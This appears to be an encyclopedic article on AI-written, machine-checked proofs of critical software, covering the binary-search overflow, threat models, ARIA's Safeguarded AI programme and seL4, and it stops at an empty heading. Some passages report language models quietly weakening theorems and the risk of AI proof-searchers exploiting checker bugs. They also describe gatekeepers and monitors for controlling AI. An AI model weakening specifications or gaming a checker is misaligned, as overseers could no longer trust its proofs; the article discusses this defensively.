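# Guaranteed-safe AI through machine-checked proofs of critical components

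## What a machine-checked proof says about a program

Guaranteed-safe AI through machine-checked proofs is an approach to AI safety in which AI systems write mathematical proofs about software and a small trusted program checks them. Each proof shows that a particular piece of software or control system cannot behave in certain harmful ways that people specified in advance. The approach focuses on components that much else depends on: operating-system kernels (the innermost layer of software, which controls access to memory and devices), cryptographic code, proof checkers, and the software that limits what AI agents may do. It aims for societal resilience, meaning that infrastructure and institutions keep working through AI-driven attacks and AI failures.

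Formal verification, the underlying technique, means proving that a program or design meets a specification (a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do) for all inputs the specification covers. The technique is decades older than today's AI, but for most of that time only specialists used it because the proofs took so much labour. According to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025), verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took half a person-day per line of code. AI systems now write long proofs in days, which makes it practical to verify much more software.

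Words like "proved" and "guaranteed" tend to suggest more than a machine-checked proof establishes. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of security proofs, that many people who hear that a system is "proved secure" assume it can withstand any attack. One line of arithmetic is enough to illustrate what a proof does establish.

### The midpoint of a binary search

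Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeated halving. The program keeps two positions, lo and hi, between which the wanted entry must lie if it is in the list at all. It looks at the entry halfway between them, discards the half that cannot contain the wanted entry, and repeats. A list of a billion entries takes about 30 rounds. To find the halfway position, the program computes

mid = (lo + hi) / 2

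and rounds down to a whole number.

This position must at least stay within the part of the list still being searched, because a program that reads outside that part may read memory that does not belong to the list. A specification can therefore require that whenever 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the result satisfies lo ≤ mid ≤ hi.

The proof starts from lo ≤ hi. Adding lo to both sides gives 2lo ≤ lo + hi, and adding hi to both sides gives lo + hi ≤ 2hi. Halving both results gives lo ≤ (lo + hi)/2 ≤ hi. Rounding the middle term down gives mid, which is still at least lo because lo is a whole number, and still at most hi because rounding down never increases a number.

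To make this a machine-checked proof, someone writes it in a formal language with the help of a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. In Lean it fits on two lines:

```
theorem midpoint_in_range (lo hi : Nat) (h : lo ≤ hi) :
    lo ≤ (lo + hi) / 2 ∧ (lo + hi) / 2 ≤ hi := by omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, where `∧` means "and" and `Nat` stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on, with no upper limit). `omega` calls an automatic procedure that searches for a proof. The proof checker, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, then checks any proof the procedure finds.

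An ordinary program variable has an upper limit, which for a signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. If lo and hi are both 1,500,000,000, their midpoint should be the same number, but their sum is 3,000,000,000, which does not fit. A typical machine wraps round, in effect subtracting 2³² (4,294,967,296), and gets −1,294,967,296. Half of that is −647,483,648, so the program looks for an entry at a negative position.

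*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported this mistake in the binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in a well-known programming textbook, where it went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had made the same error in Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The code-checking tool for the Rust programming language now warns programmers who write the midpoint calculation by hand that it can overflow.

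Bentley's proof was not machine-checked, though machine checking would not have helped. The theorem above is true and Lean accepts it, but it is about numbers that the program does not use.

### Repairing the code and the model

The usual repair computes the distance first:

mid = lo + (hi − lo) / 2

A new proof also needs a new model, in which every number has 32 bits and every intermediate result must fit. Suppose again that 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi. Then hi − lo lies between 0 and hi, so the subtraction fits. Half of it, rounded down, lies between 0 and hi − lo. Adding lo gives a number between lo and hi, as required, so the addition fits too.

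Software can find both the errors and the proofs unaided in small cases like this one. Erkok gave the two versions to an automatic solver in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*. The solver returned a counterexample for the old line (lo = 2,147,475,456 and hi = 2,147,483,646, with a midpoint of −4,097) and a proof for the repaired line.

The repair can fail when its assumption doesn't hold. The manual for Kani, a verification tool for Rust, includes the same exercise with a warning that the caller must ensure lo is no larger than hi. Otherwise hi − lo is negative, which the exercise's unsigned numbers cannot represent. With signed numbers, negative positions can also cause problems. For lo = −2,000,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the repaired line overflows, while the old line correctly gives 0. Neither case arises in a binary search, because lo starts at zero and never decreases,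 and the loop stops once lo exceeds hi. Anyone who copies the line into another program has to show again that neither case can arise.

All the guarantees in later sections have the form that this example has by now taken on:

*Under assumptions A and model M, program P satisfies specification S.*

The proof shows that for every input A allows, if P runs as M describes, the outcome meets S. In the midpoint example that follows, S is always lo ≤ mid ≤ hi.

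| Program P | Model M | Assumption A | Does P satisfy S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (lo + hi) / 2 | unlimited integers | 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi | yes |
| (lo + hi) / 2 | signed 32-bit integers | 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi | no: lo = hi = 1,500,000,000 |
| lo + (hi − lo) / 2 | signed 32-bit integers | 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi | yes |
| lo + (hi − lo) / 2 | signed 32-bit integers | lo ≤ hi | no: lo = −2,000,000,000, hi = 2,000,000,000 |

S needs as much scrutiny as A and M. A function that always returns lo satisfies lo ≤ mid ≤ hi. A search that uses it still gives right answers, but it moves through the list one entry at a time and may need a billion rounds where 30 would do. Erkok and the Kani manual therefore use a stricter specification, which requires the result to equal what the plain formula gives in 64-bit arithmetic, where the sum cannot overflow. The repaired line also meets this specification, because adding the whole number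 lo before or after rounding down gives the same result.

### Testing and proof

A test runs the program on one input and checks the result. The few lines of algebra above cover all of the 32-bit midpoint's permitted inputs, of which there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 73 years.

Random testing of the midpoint line alone would have exposed the error almost at once, because about half of all permitted pairs overflow. But people normally test a search on actual lists, and the error can appear only in lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which Bloch calls inconceivable for the 1980s. No number of tests on smaller lists would have found it. Attackers, however, deliberately look for inputs that cause harm, even if only one in 10¹⁸ does.

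A test can also trigger an error without detecting it. The manual for Kani, a verification tool, gives an example of a function that reads one place past the end of a list. Tests on random inputs passed because the illegal read did not happen to crash the program, but Kani flagged it.

How far testing falls short depends on how rare failures have to be. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, work this out for airliners, whose critical systems may fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of surviving another n hours. Testing alone would therefore take roughly a billion hours, or 115,000 years. But if knowledge of the design gives strong prior grounds for thinking that the system has no faults, n hours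 without failure can support a forecast for another 10n. A proof can supply part of those grounds if it is about the right model, which tests can help check. Bloch likewise concludes from the midpoint bug that programs should be both proved and tested.

### What the assumptions cover

When a proof concerns security against attacks, its assumptions must include a threat model, which states what the attacker can and cannot do. Murray and van Oorschot quote a 2017 workshop report's claim that formal methods can prove a system "secure against all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". Because of the qualification in brackets, "all possible attacks" means only the attacks that the model can express.

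The model of a computer used in a proof can easily omit something an attacker can exploit. One research group proved that, on a certain kind of ARM processor, a program leaks no information to another program with separate memory. Their model included registers and memory but no clock, so the proof covers only attackers who cannot measure time. Real attackers can learn a good deal from how long a computation takes. In a row-hammer attack, a program reads some memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring cells change their contents. Models of computers generally assume that a cell changes only when something writes to it. A row-hammer attack can therefore compromise a verified system without refuting the theorem, which is about the model.

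Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the small print of an insurance policy and sort them into three groups by who can do something about them. The first group concerns the set-up, which whoever installs the system can enforce, for instance by switching off a feature. The second concerns the attacker's abilities, which the installer cannot control, and they see a temptation to make a proof go through by assuming a weaker attacker. The third concerns the world at large, chiefly that the hardware works as documented.

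The proof is still useful because it replaces doubt about thousands of lines of code with doubt about a list of assumptions that people can inspect one at a time. This is a large gain if someone actually inspects them. But Murray and van Oorschot also show that some assumptions are never listed because they are buried in the model. The processor model in the ARM proof was about 7,000 lines long.

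### Designs, source code and machine code

The theorem about `Nat` proves that halving is sound as a design, but not that any particular program implements it.

A proof about source code takes the rules of the programming language as its model, and those rules differ between languages. In Java, a sum that is too large wraps round to a negative number by definition. The C standard leaves the result of such a sum undefined, so a proof cannot assume anything about what happens. Bloch's first repair for C relied on a signed sum that could overflow, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader wrote in.

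However, a compiler translates source code into machine instructions before a computer runs it, and a faulty compiler can turn a proved program into a wrong one. This risk can be addressed by proving the compiler correct, or by proving properties of the machine code directly, with the processor's instruction set as the model. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of the second kind for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The instruction set is still an idealisation of the hardware, and it leaves out effects such as row-hammer attacks, which flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

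The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but has no proof of its own. Its size depends on the level of the proof. According to *Trust*, a guide for Lean users, anyone who relies on a theorem about a Lean program has to trust Lean's logic, the proof checker, and the computer that ran the checker. Anyone who relies on the compiled program must also trust the Lean compiler, a C compiler, and any hand-written code that replaces Lean functions. The list is longer for a real product such as seL4, whose *What the Proofs Assume* includes hand-written assembly code, start-up code, and hardware management.

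*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment with lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. An AI agent tested the library by fuzzing, which means running it on many automatically generated inputs. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the unproved C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If a malicious file sets n to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest value a 64-bit machine can hold, the sum overflows, as in the midpoint error, and wraps round to 23. The program then reads data into a space far too small for it.

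### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

A formal proof consists of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list. "Add lo to both sides" is such a step. Checking the proof means comparing every step with its rule, which is tedious but requires no insight, so a computer can do it well.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Someone has to guess useful intermediate claims. Proving a whole binary search correct, for example, requires a claim that stays true in every round of the loop, such as "if the entry is in the list, it lies between lo and hi". That claim is obvious, but a large program may need thousands of claims, most of them not obvious.

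Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates the imbalance. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took experts months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI system, produced a machine-checked version in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Because a computer checks the proof, nobody has to read those lines to know that it holds.

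*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken a specialist several months by hand. This time the specialist wrote none of the proof, but told Claude what to work on next and gave advice when it got stuck. Most of the correction came from the proof checker, which rejected faulty attempts until one passed. Kleppmann considers proof-writing one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any nonsense a model produces, and the model has to try again.

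In 1997, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* proposed that whoever supplies a program should also supply a proof that it is safe. The recipient publishes the safety rules in advance, checks the proof on arrival and, if it passes, runs the program without having to trust the supplier. Tampering with the program or the proof will usually make the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the changed program is safe too. The part that the recipient must trust can be small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system of this kind with a trusted computing base of under 2,700 lines.

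The statement, however, must not be left to the AI. The specialist with the compiler proof warns that language models sometimes weaken a theorem without notice to make it easier to prove, and the proof checker will still accept the proof. Lean's manual advises users to treat any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as possibly malicious, and describes how to check one. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the AI submits its own file. A tool called comparator then checks that the AI's theorem and every definition it uses match the original exactly, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. In its strictest setting, it also runs the proof through several independently written proof checkers. The AI's file stays in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, throughout the process in case it contains an attack on the computer.

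### Four ways a valid guarantee can disappoint

With all this in place, a guarantee can still let its users down in four ways.

- **Wrong specification.** The program does what the specification requires, and people needed something else. The midpoint function that always returns lo is a harmless case.
- **False assumption.** The real machine, user or attacker does something that the assumptions or the model rule out, as when a sum exceeds 32 bits or a row-hammer attack changes memory that nobody wrote to.
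- **Faulty checker.** The proof checker accepts a proof that it should have rejected. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed an error that allowed a malicious program to get any theorem accepted, true or false.
- **Attack by another route.** The proved component holds, and the attacker goes round it. In lean-zip, the code that opens archive files had no proofs, and a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes of data was enough to crash the program.

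## From proving AI systems safe to proving components: the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The researchers who proposed machine-checked proofs as an answer to the dangers of advanced AI at first wanted to prove the AI itself safe. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches humans at most intellectual work) so that it provably meets requirements written by humans. They called this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI. They reasoned that an AI much cleverer than its makers, or a criminal using one, may find a way round a filter, a test or a human supervisor, but that neither can do what is mathematically impossible.

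Neural networks are hard to prove theorems about because they consist of billions of learned numbers rather than a program that someone can read. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that AI systems could study a trained network, extract the algorithms it has learned, and rewrite them as ordinary code. That code could then carry a proof, as Necula had proposed for programs from untrusted suppliers. They also wanted secure hardware that would carry out an action only after checking that it met a formal specification. The plan works only if the code retains the network's abilities, which is far from obvious for an ability such as holding a conversation.

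Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, who included both Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which of those effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model

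This guarantee has the same form as the one in the midpoint example, with the AI system as the program P, the world model as M and the safety specification as S. The hard part is now M. For a binary search, M is arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, but for an AI that runs an electricity grid, it has to include the weather, demand, ageing transformers and the people who repair them.

Few projects could have the best version of all three parts, so Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. The lowest level for the world model is to have none. Higher levels include a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, then a causal model that human experts have fully audited, then a model with a proof that it faithfully simplifies the laws of physics. The highest level again uses no particular model, because the guarantee must hold in every possible world. Specifications range from none at all to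 one that captures everything people might want in any situation. Verifiers range from no checking, through various kinds of testing, to bounds on the probability of harm and formal proof. A low level on any scale limits the overall guarantee, so even a flawless proof guarantees little about the real world if it relies on a poor simulator.

### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple got the chance to try this at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. He became the first director of its £59m Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

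The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. Human experts, with help from AI, would write the world model and the safety specification. The powerful AI would then propose a solution, such as a controller for part of the grid, together with a certificate. The certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check and, if valid, implies that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper would check it and release the solution only if the certificate was valid. While the controller ran, a monitor would compare incoming observations with the world model and could hand over to a simpler backup controller when something looked wrong.

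A specification for such a system can allow some risk of harm. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing.

ARIA divided the work into three strands. Mathematicians and software developers would build the languages and tools. According to an earlier version of the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, a single non-profit would receive £18m to develop the machine learning, and up to five teams had 3.5 months of funding to write full proposals for it. Other teams would apply the result to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

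ARIA also hoped that working examples would help build political agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Without that agreement, the technique would do much less for the public, because a gatekeeper limits harm only from an AI whose owner chooses to use one.

### Why ARIA changed course

By November 2025 Dalrymple no longer thought that the £18m was worth spending on machine learning. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that for a year every new frontier model had been more capable than he had expected at that point. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this. He now expected AI companies to produce many of the capabilities he needed without ARIA's money. With applications about to close, he told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than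 not reject every applicant. The officer asked what would happen if they stopped the process right then, and they stopped it.

The applications strand changed a few months later. It was meant to demonstrate a way of offering AI to customers with much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. That made sense while there was a chance that developers would keep the riskiest models out of general use. By early 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, progress had ruled that out. ARIA dropped its planned second call for projects on physical systems such as energy grids, let the existing projects finish, and turned the strand towards cybersecurity.

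In the May 2026 thesis, Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She therefore replaced the old aim with improving societal resilience.

Fast progress explains why ARIA stopped funding machine learning. It doesn't on its own explain the retreat from gatekeepers, since more capable AI would seem to make gatekeepers more urgent. The other two developments explain that retreat. If powerful models are already on general sale and governments are unlikely to agree on restrictions in time, a safer way of deploying AI has to compete with a less safe one that is already available, and nobody has to choose the safer one.

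Resilience does not depend on everyone's agreement. A water company can install a verified gateway whatever AI developers in other countries do, and the gateway then protects it against anybody's AI. However, the guarantee is much narrower. The gatekeeper plan was to prove a theorem about what an AI system does to the world, whereas a theorem about a gateway covers only the gateway and still holds if an AI behaves badly somewhere else.

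The programme still faces the question of whether AI systems can be trusted. A proof checker protects against false proofs, but AI agents also help to write the specifications, models and code. Ammann's open questions include how much ARIA can gain from agents that are only partly reliable, and whether it should assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

Dalrymple gave practical reasons for turning to software first. If AI was going to change society sooner than he had thought, the programme had to have an effect sooner, and feedback comes faster in information technology than in, say, the electricity industry. Software has another advantage, which he did not mention in the interview. Engineers design computers to follow written rules, so a world model for software can start from those rules. People disagree about whether anyone can model the physical world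 well enough for such proofs to mean much.

His preferred first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between two points over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for such connections but now often use the internet, which exposes them to attackers anywhere in the world.

The £18m went to the tools. Ammann wants a system in which many AI agents can work on the same large proof at once, each on its own copy. A shared database would accept a new theorem only after checking its proof. People can then concentrate on specifications and assumptions, and part of the money pays for software that helps them find mistakes there, for instance by showing surprising cases that a specification allows. ARIA will release the tools as open source, and Dalrymple expected AI companies to train their models with them, because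 a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests.

### Why "pure cyber" might favour defenders

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20m for teams to build and verify security-critical software. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), opens with an argument about attackers and defenders.

ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage today, even when both sides are equally skilled, because a defender has to secure every way into a system and an attacker needs only one chain of flaws that leads to the goal. AI adds to this advantage by making flaws easier to find. ARIA's examples are from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which its maker Mozilla rated as high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The attacking side has improved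 further since then. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range (a practice environment for attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

ARIA nevertheless regards the attackers' advantage as a product of how people build software, which could therefore change. It defines "pure cyber" as operations that consist of sending bits through wires. The target of such an operation is code running on hardware that the attacker can reach over a network or a bus (the wiring that connects parts of a computer). The argument then goes as follows:

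1. A pure cyberattack works by finding an input or a sequence of interactions that puts the system into a state its designers did not intend.
2. The possible behaviours of a system are bounded and can in principle be described completely.
3. Designers can therefore specify which behaviours they intend and prove that the implementation never leaves them.
4. Once they have done so, in ARIA's words, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find."

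The definition of pure cyber excludes several of the most common ways into an organisation. It leaves out misconfigured systems and social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into helping. It also leaves out physical side channels (such as the power a chip draws while it handles a secret) and supply-chain compromise, in which the attacker tampers with a product before it reaches the customer. ARIA accepts that these threats are serious, and estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It expects that defenders who have closed the pure-cyber routes could spend their limited resources on the others.

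### How far the argument holds

The argument is sound for a single component with the right specification. A tested program becomes less safe as attackers improve, because they find more of the flaws that the tests missed. The repaired midpoint line stays just as safe however much computing power an attacker has, which better testing cannot guarantee. If AI keeps getting better at finding flaws, this difference between proof and testing will grow.

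The step from "unintended" behaviour to a written specification is less reliable. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password puts the system into an intended state. A specification may also be too weak, as it was for the midpoint function that always returns lo. A gateway that blocks all messages meets the requirement to let no unauthorised message through, but it would shut down the plant it protects. ARIA acknowledges in the same call that the specification, the threat model and the trusted computing base can all be faulty, and it pays for a team of attackers for this reason.

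The boundary of pure cyber is also less clear than the definition suggests. A row-hammer attack has a physical effect, but the attacker carries it out entirely by running code, and timing attacks are similar. ARIA excludes physical side channels but lists side channels in a processor's internal design among the places where an attacker can still operate below verified software.

It proposes extending the proofs downwards, from source code to machine code, then to the processor's instruction set and eventually to the circuits. Much of this range does not yet have a description precise enough to prove theorems about. Manufacturers typically describe an instruction set in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and the ambiguities become apparent when two processors built from the same description behave differently. Researchers have also not settled how to describe what happens when several processor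 cores use the same memory at once. Describing a system's behaviour completely is therefore still a research aim.

A larger difficulty is that proving one component secure can do little to protect a whole organisation, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose an attacker has ten independent ways into a network, each with a 30% chance of containing a usable flaw. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the defender replaces one of the ten with a component proved to have no flaws, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%.

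Now suppose that all ten routes also pass through one gateway, which has a 30% chance of a usable flaw. The attacker needs a flaw in the gateway as well as in one of the routes, so the chance of success is 0.3 × 97%, or about 29%. A proof that removes every usable flaw from the gateway reduces this to zero for these ten routes. A proof therefore helps most at a point that the attacker cannot avoid. The numbers are invented, but the contrast does not depend on them.

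ARIA's argument supports a lasting advantage for defenders only at particular places. Whether defenders gain an overall advantage depends on how many such places exist, how many of them people can specify well, and how soon operators install the verified versions. ARIA's main precedent is HACMS, a US defence research programme in which vehicles with verified software, including a helicopter, withstood determined attacks. HACMS is good evidence for an advantage at particular places, but it could not test the claim about whole economies. The AI Security Institute's range cannot test that claim either, because attackers' success there shows how strong they have become but not how they would fare against proved components.

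### What makes a good target

Accordingly, ARIA looks for software components in which a guarantee of correctness would reduce risk far beyond the component itself. It names three features that can give a component this wider effect.

The component may sit at a choke-point or a trust boundary, where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Examples include gateways and the software that checks a computer's other software at startup. Many other systems may depend on the component, so that one proof protects them all. There should also be a believable path to adoption, for instance because the new component can replace an old one without other changes, or because the maintainers of widely used software would accept it.

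It must also be possible to state a meaningful security specification and back it with machine-checked evidence. Applicants must say exactly what they will prove, against which threat model, what remains in the trusted computing base, and whether the claim is about source code, machine code or something in between. A payroll program used by one company might be easy to specify and verify, but it would be a poor target because little else depends on it. An entire web browser is obviously important, but nobody could write down everything it should do. The part of the browser that isolates one website from another is a more promising candidate.

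ARIA also wants the targets to grow as AI improves, ideally in a series where each step is useful on its own and prepares for a harder one. For SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers, a team could start with the code that handles incoming messages and logins and work up to a complete replacement server.

The call names four areas of special interest. One is critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Operators there often cannot replace old software or switch it off for long, so ARIA favours components that they can add at the edges of their existing systems, such as verified gateways for remote access. A second area is software that much of the digital world runs on, including operating systems, browsers, compilers and update systems.

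The remaining two areas reflect the growing use of AI. One is the software and hardware that run AI models for customers, where a break-in could expose one customer's data to another or let a thief copy the model. The other is the proof tools themselves. ARIA expects that AI systems searching for proofs will find any error in a proof checker, because getting an invalid proof accepted is an easy way to succeed. Such an error would undermine every guarantee that relies on the checker.

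Verified software protects people only if it is installed, so ARIA's terms are meant to get it into use. ARIA rejects proposals that would end as research prototypes. Teams own what they build, but if they have taken no steps towards using or selling it within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require them to release the code. Teams must publish all specifications and proofs in any case, so that outsiders can check what has been proved. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which presents the call to a wider audience, compares the task to the worldwide effort to fix computers before the year 2000. That effort had a fixed deadline, which made it easier to persuade organisations to replace working software.

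### Six weeks to build, one week to attack

The work runs in eight-week cycles. Each blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving its properties. A separate red team then has one week to try to break it. In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees its next target with ARIA. The cycles are short because nobody knows what AI will be able to prove six months ahead, and a target that looks ambitious at the start of a longer project could be routine by the end.

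ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams with about £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one red team with £2m to £3m. A typical blue team has two to four people and may spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, on average. At most eight cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so computing could use around half of a team's grant.

The same organisation cannot serve on both the red and blue teams. The red team can watch a blue team's work throughout the six weeks, which gives it a better view of the component than most real attackers would have. It must attack the whole case for the component's security, including the specification and assumptions, which a proof checker cannot validate. It must also supply reproducible evidence of any successful break.

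A week of attack is a short test, however. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule for systems that have run without failure. By that rule, a component that withstands one week of attack has about an even chance of withstanding a second, if there is no other evidence. If the proof's model is wrong, that week may be the only evidence that the component is secure, and real attackers will have years and better AI.

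### The eight projects

ARIA has since chosen eight projects and raised the total to £22m, an average of £2.75m each. ARIA describes them on its programme page as ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. They cover production-grade software and hardware, although the original call asked only for software components.

Both named targets fit the criteria. Software that confines AI agents is a choke-point. If every action an agent takes has to pass through that software, a proof about it limits what the agent can do even after an attacker has taken control of the agent. Android code is widely reused, so a single verified component could reach a very large number of phones through ordinary updates. It may be harder to specify, since phone software deals with many kinds of hardware and a lot of older code.

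The call scheduled the first projects to start on 1 September 2026, so their first cycle would end in late October. In early December, ARIA's programme page had no results from the red team. ARIA had planned for the red team to handle three to five blue teams at once, so eight projects may strain its capacity.

ARIA reopened the call for blue teams on a rolling basis, with a cut-off on 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*. ARIA expects to support only a small number of further projects through the call, and may fund none in a given round.

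## Early proofs under attack: a kernel, a compiler and a helicopter

HACMS, ARIA's main precedent, relied on two large machine-checked proofs that specialists had already written by hand, one for the operating-system kernel seL4 and one for the C compiler CompCert. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes both as crucial to the decision by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to fund the programme.

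### From specification to binary

A kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, so nothing protects the rest of the computer from a mistake in it. seL4 is a microkernel, so its designers moved as much as possible out of the kernel, including device drivers, and kept basic services such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. These services take 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a capability, a token that grants that permission.

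Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved in Isabelle that the C code does what its specification requires. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel:

- The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, without stating how. It has 4,900 lines.
- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool generated its 13,000 lines from a prototype that the team had written in the language Haskell.
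- The C code itself comes to 15,000 lines once another tool has translated it into Isabelle's language.

One description *refines* another if the second allows every behavior that the first allows. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract one. To establish a further property of the kernel, one can therefore often prove it about the abstract specification, which is a third as long, and the result carries over to the C code.

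Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, statements that every kernel operation must keep true. One is that any reference the kernel might still use points to an object of the expected type. Deleting an object could break this invariant, because the kernel may reuse the memory for something else while an old reference to it remains. For speed, seL4 makes only a local check before reusing memory. The proof had to show, using a chain of other invariants, that if this check passes, no old references remain anywhere in the machine.

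The model lets programs outside the kernel do anything, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with a malformed request. In 2009 the proof assumed that the compiler was correct, and it also relied on the hardware and some unproved code, as seL4's proofs still do.

The team later removed the need to trust the compiler. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes an automatic proof that the binary, the machine code that runs, refines the C code. The proof covers only some processors. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists it for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V on its status page, *The seL4 verification project*. For x86-64, the usual architecture of PCs and servers, the page lists only the proof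 of the C code.

### What isolation means

The 2014 paper also covers proofs of two security properties, integrity and confidentiality, which together isolate programs from one another. Integrity means that a program cannot change data unless its capabilities permit it. Confidentiality means that if program A has no permitted way to send information to program B, then B observes exactly the same things in any two runs of the machine that differ only in A's secrets.

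Integrity carries over from the abstract specification to the C code without further work, and its proof took 7.4 person-months. Confidentiality is harder to carry over, because if a specification lets the kernel run either of two waiting programs next, an implementation could choose between them according to a secret and still refine the specification. The team had to rewrite the abstract specification to allow only one outcome in each situation, which took nearly half of the 40.7 person-months they spent on confidentiality.

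The work also revealed ways for information to leak through the kernel that surprised people who had worked on it for years. The team closed one of them by changing the scheduler. The theorem assumes the system is configured to prevent most of the others, so whoever sets it up has to close them.

### Why sources give both 20 and 27 person-years

The published figures for the cost of seL4 differ mainly because they count different work.

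| Person-years | What the figure includes |
|---|---|
| 11 | the proof about seL4's C code |
| 13 | that proof, plus designing and writing the kernel |
| about 20 | that proof and its specifications, plus 9 person-years on general proof tools and libraries |
| 22.7 | everything in the previous row, plus designing and writing the kernel |
| 27 | the 20.5 person-years for the C proof and its tools, plus 0.4 for a faster way of passing messages, 4.1 for the security properties and 2 for the binary |

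The 2009 paper gives about 20 person-years for the proof, and the entries for later proofs in the 2014 paper bring the total to 27. Neither number includes writing the kernel, which took 2.2 person-years. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives a rough total of 25 person-years for the original project, including design and coding. Toby Murray (2015), one of the team, recommended the 2014 paper as the authoritative source. Kleppmann's figure of half a person-day per line matches the 2009 figure, since 20 person-years at about 220 working days a year is 4,400 person-days for 8,700 lines.

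Klein and colleagues expected a second, similar kernel to take only 8 person-years, including the code, because the tools now existed. The first kernel's proof had about 200,000 lines in 2009, or 23 for every line of C. It had grown to 480,000 lines by 2014 and now has nearly a million.

Changes to the kernel require further proof work. One new system call that bundled existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several months to write and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. These proofs were written by hand, and AI has since sharply reduced the effort required.

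Tests and student projects had found 16 defects in the kernel's C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

### The CompCert theorem

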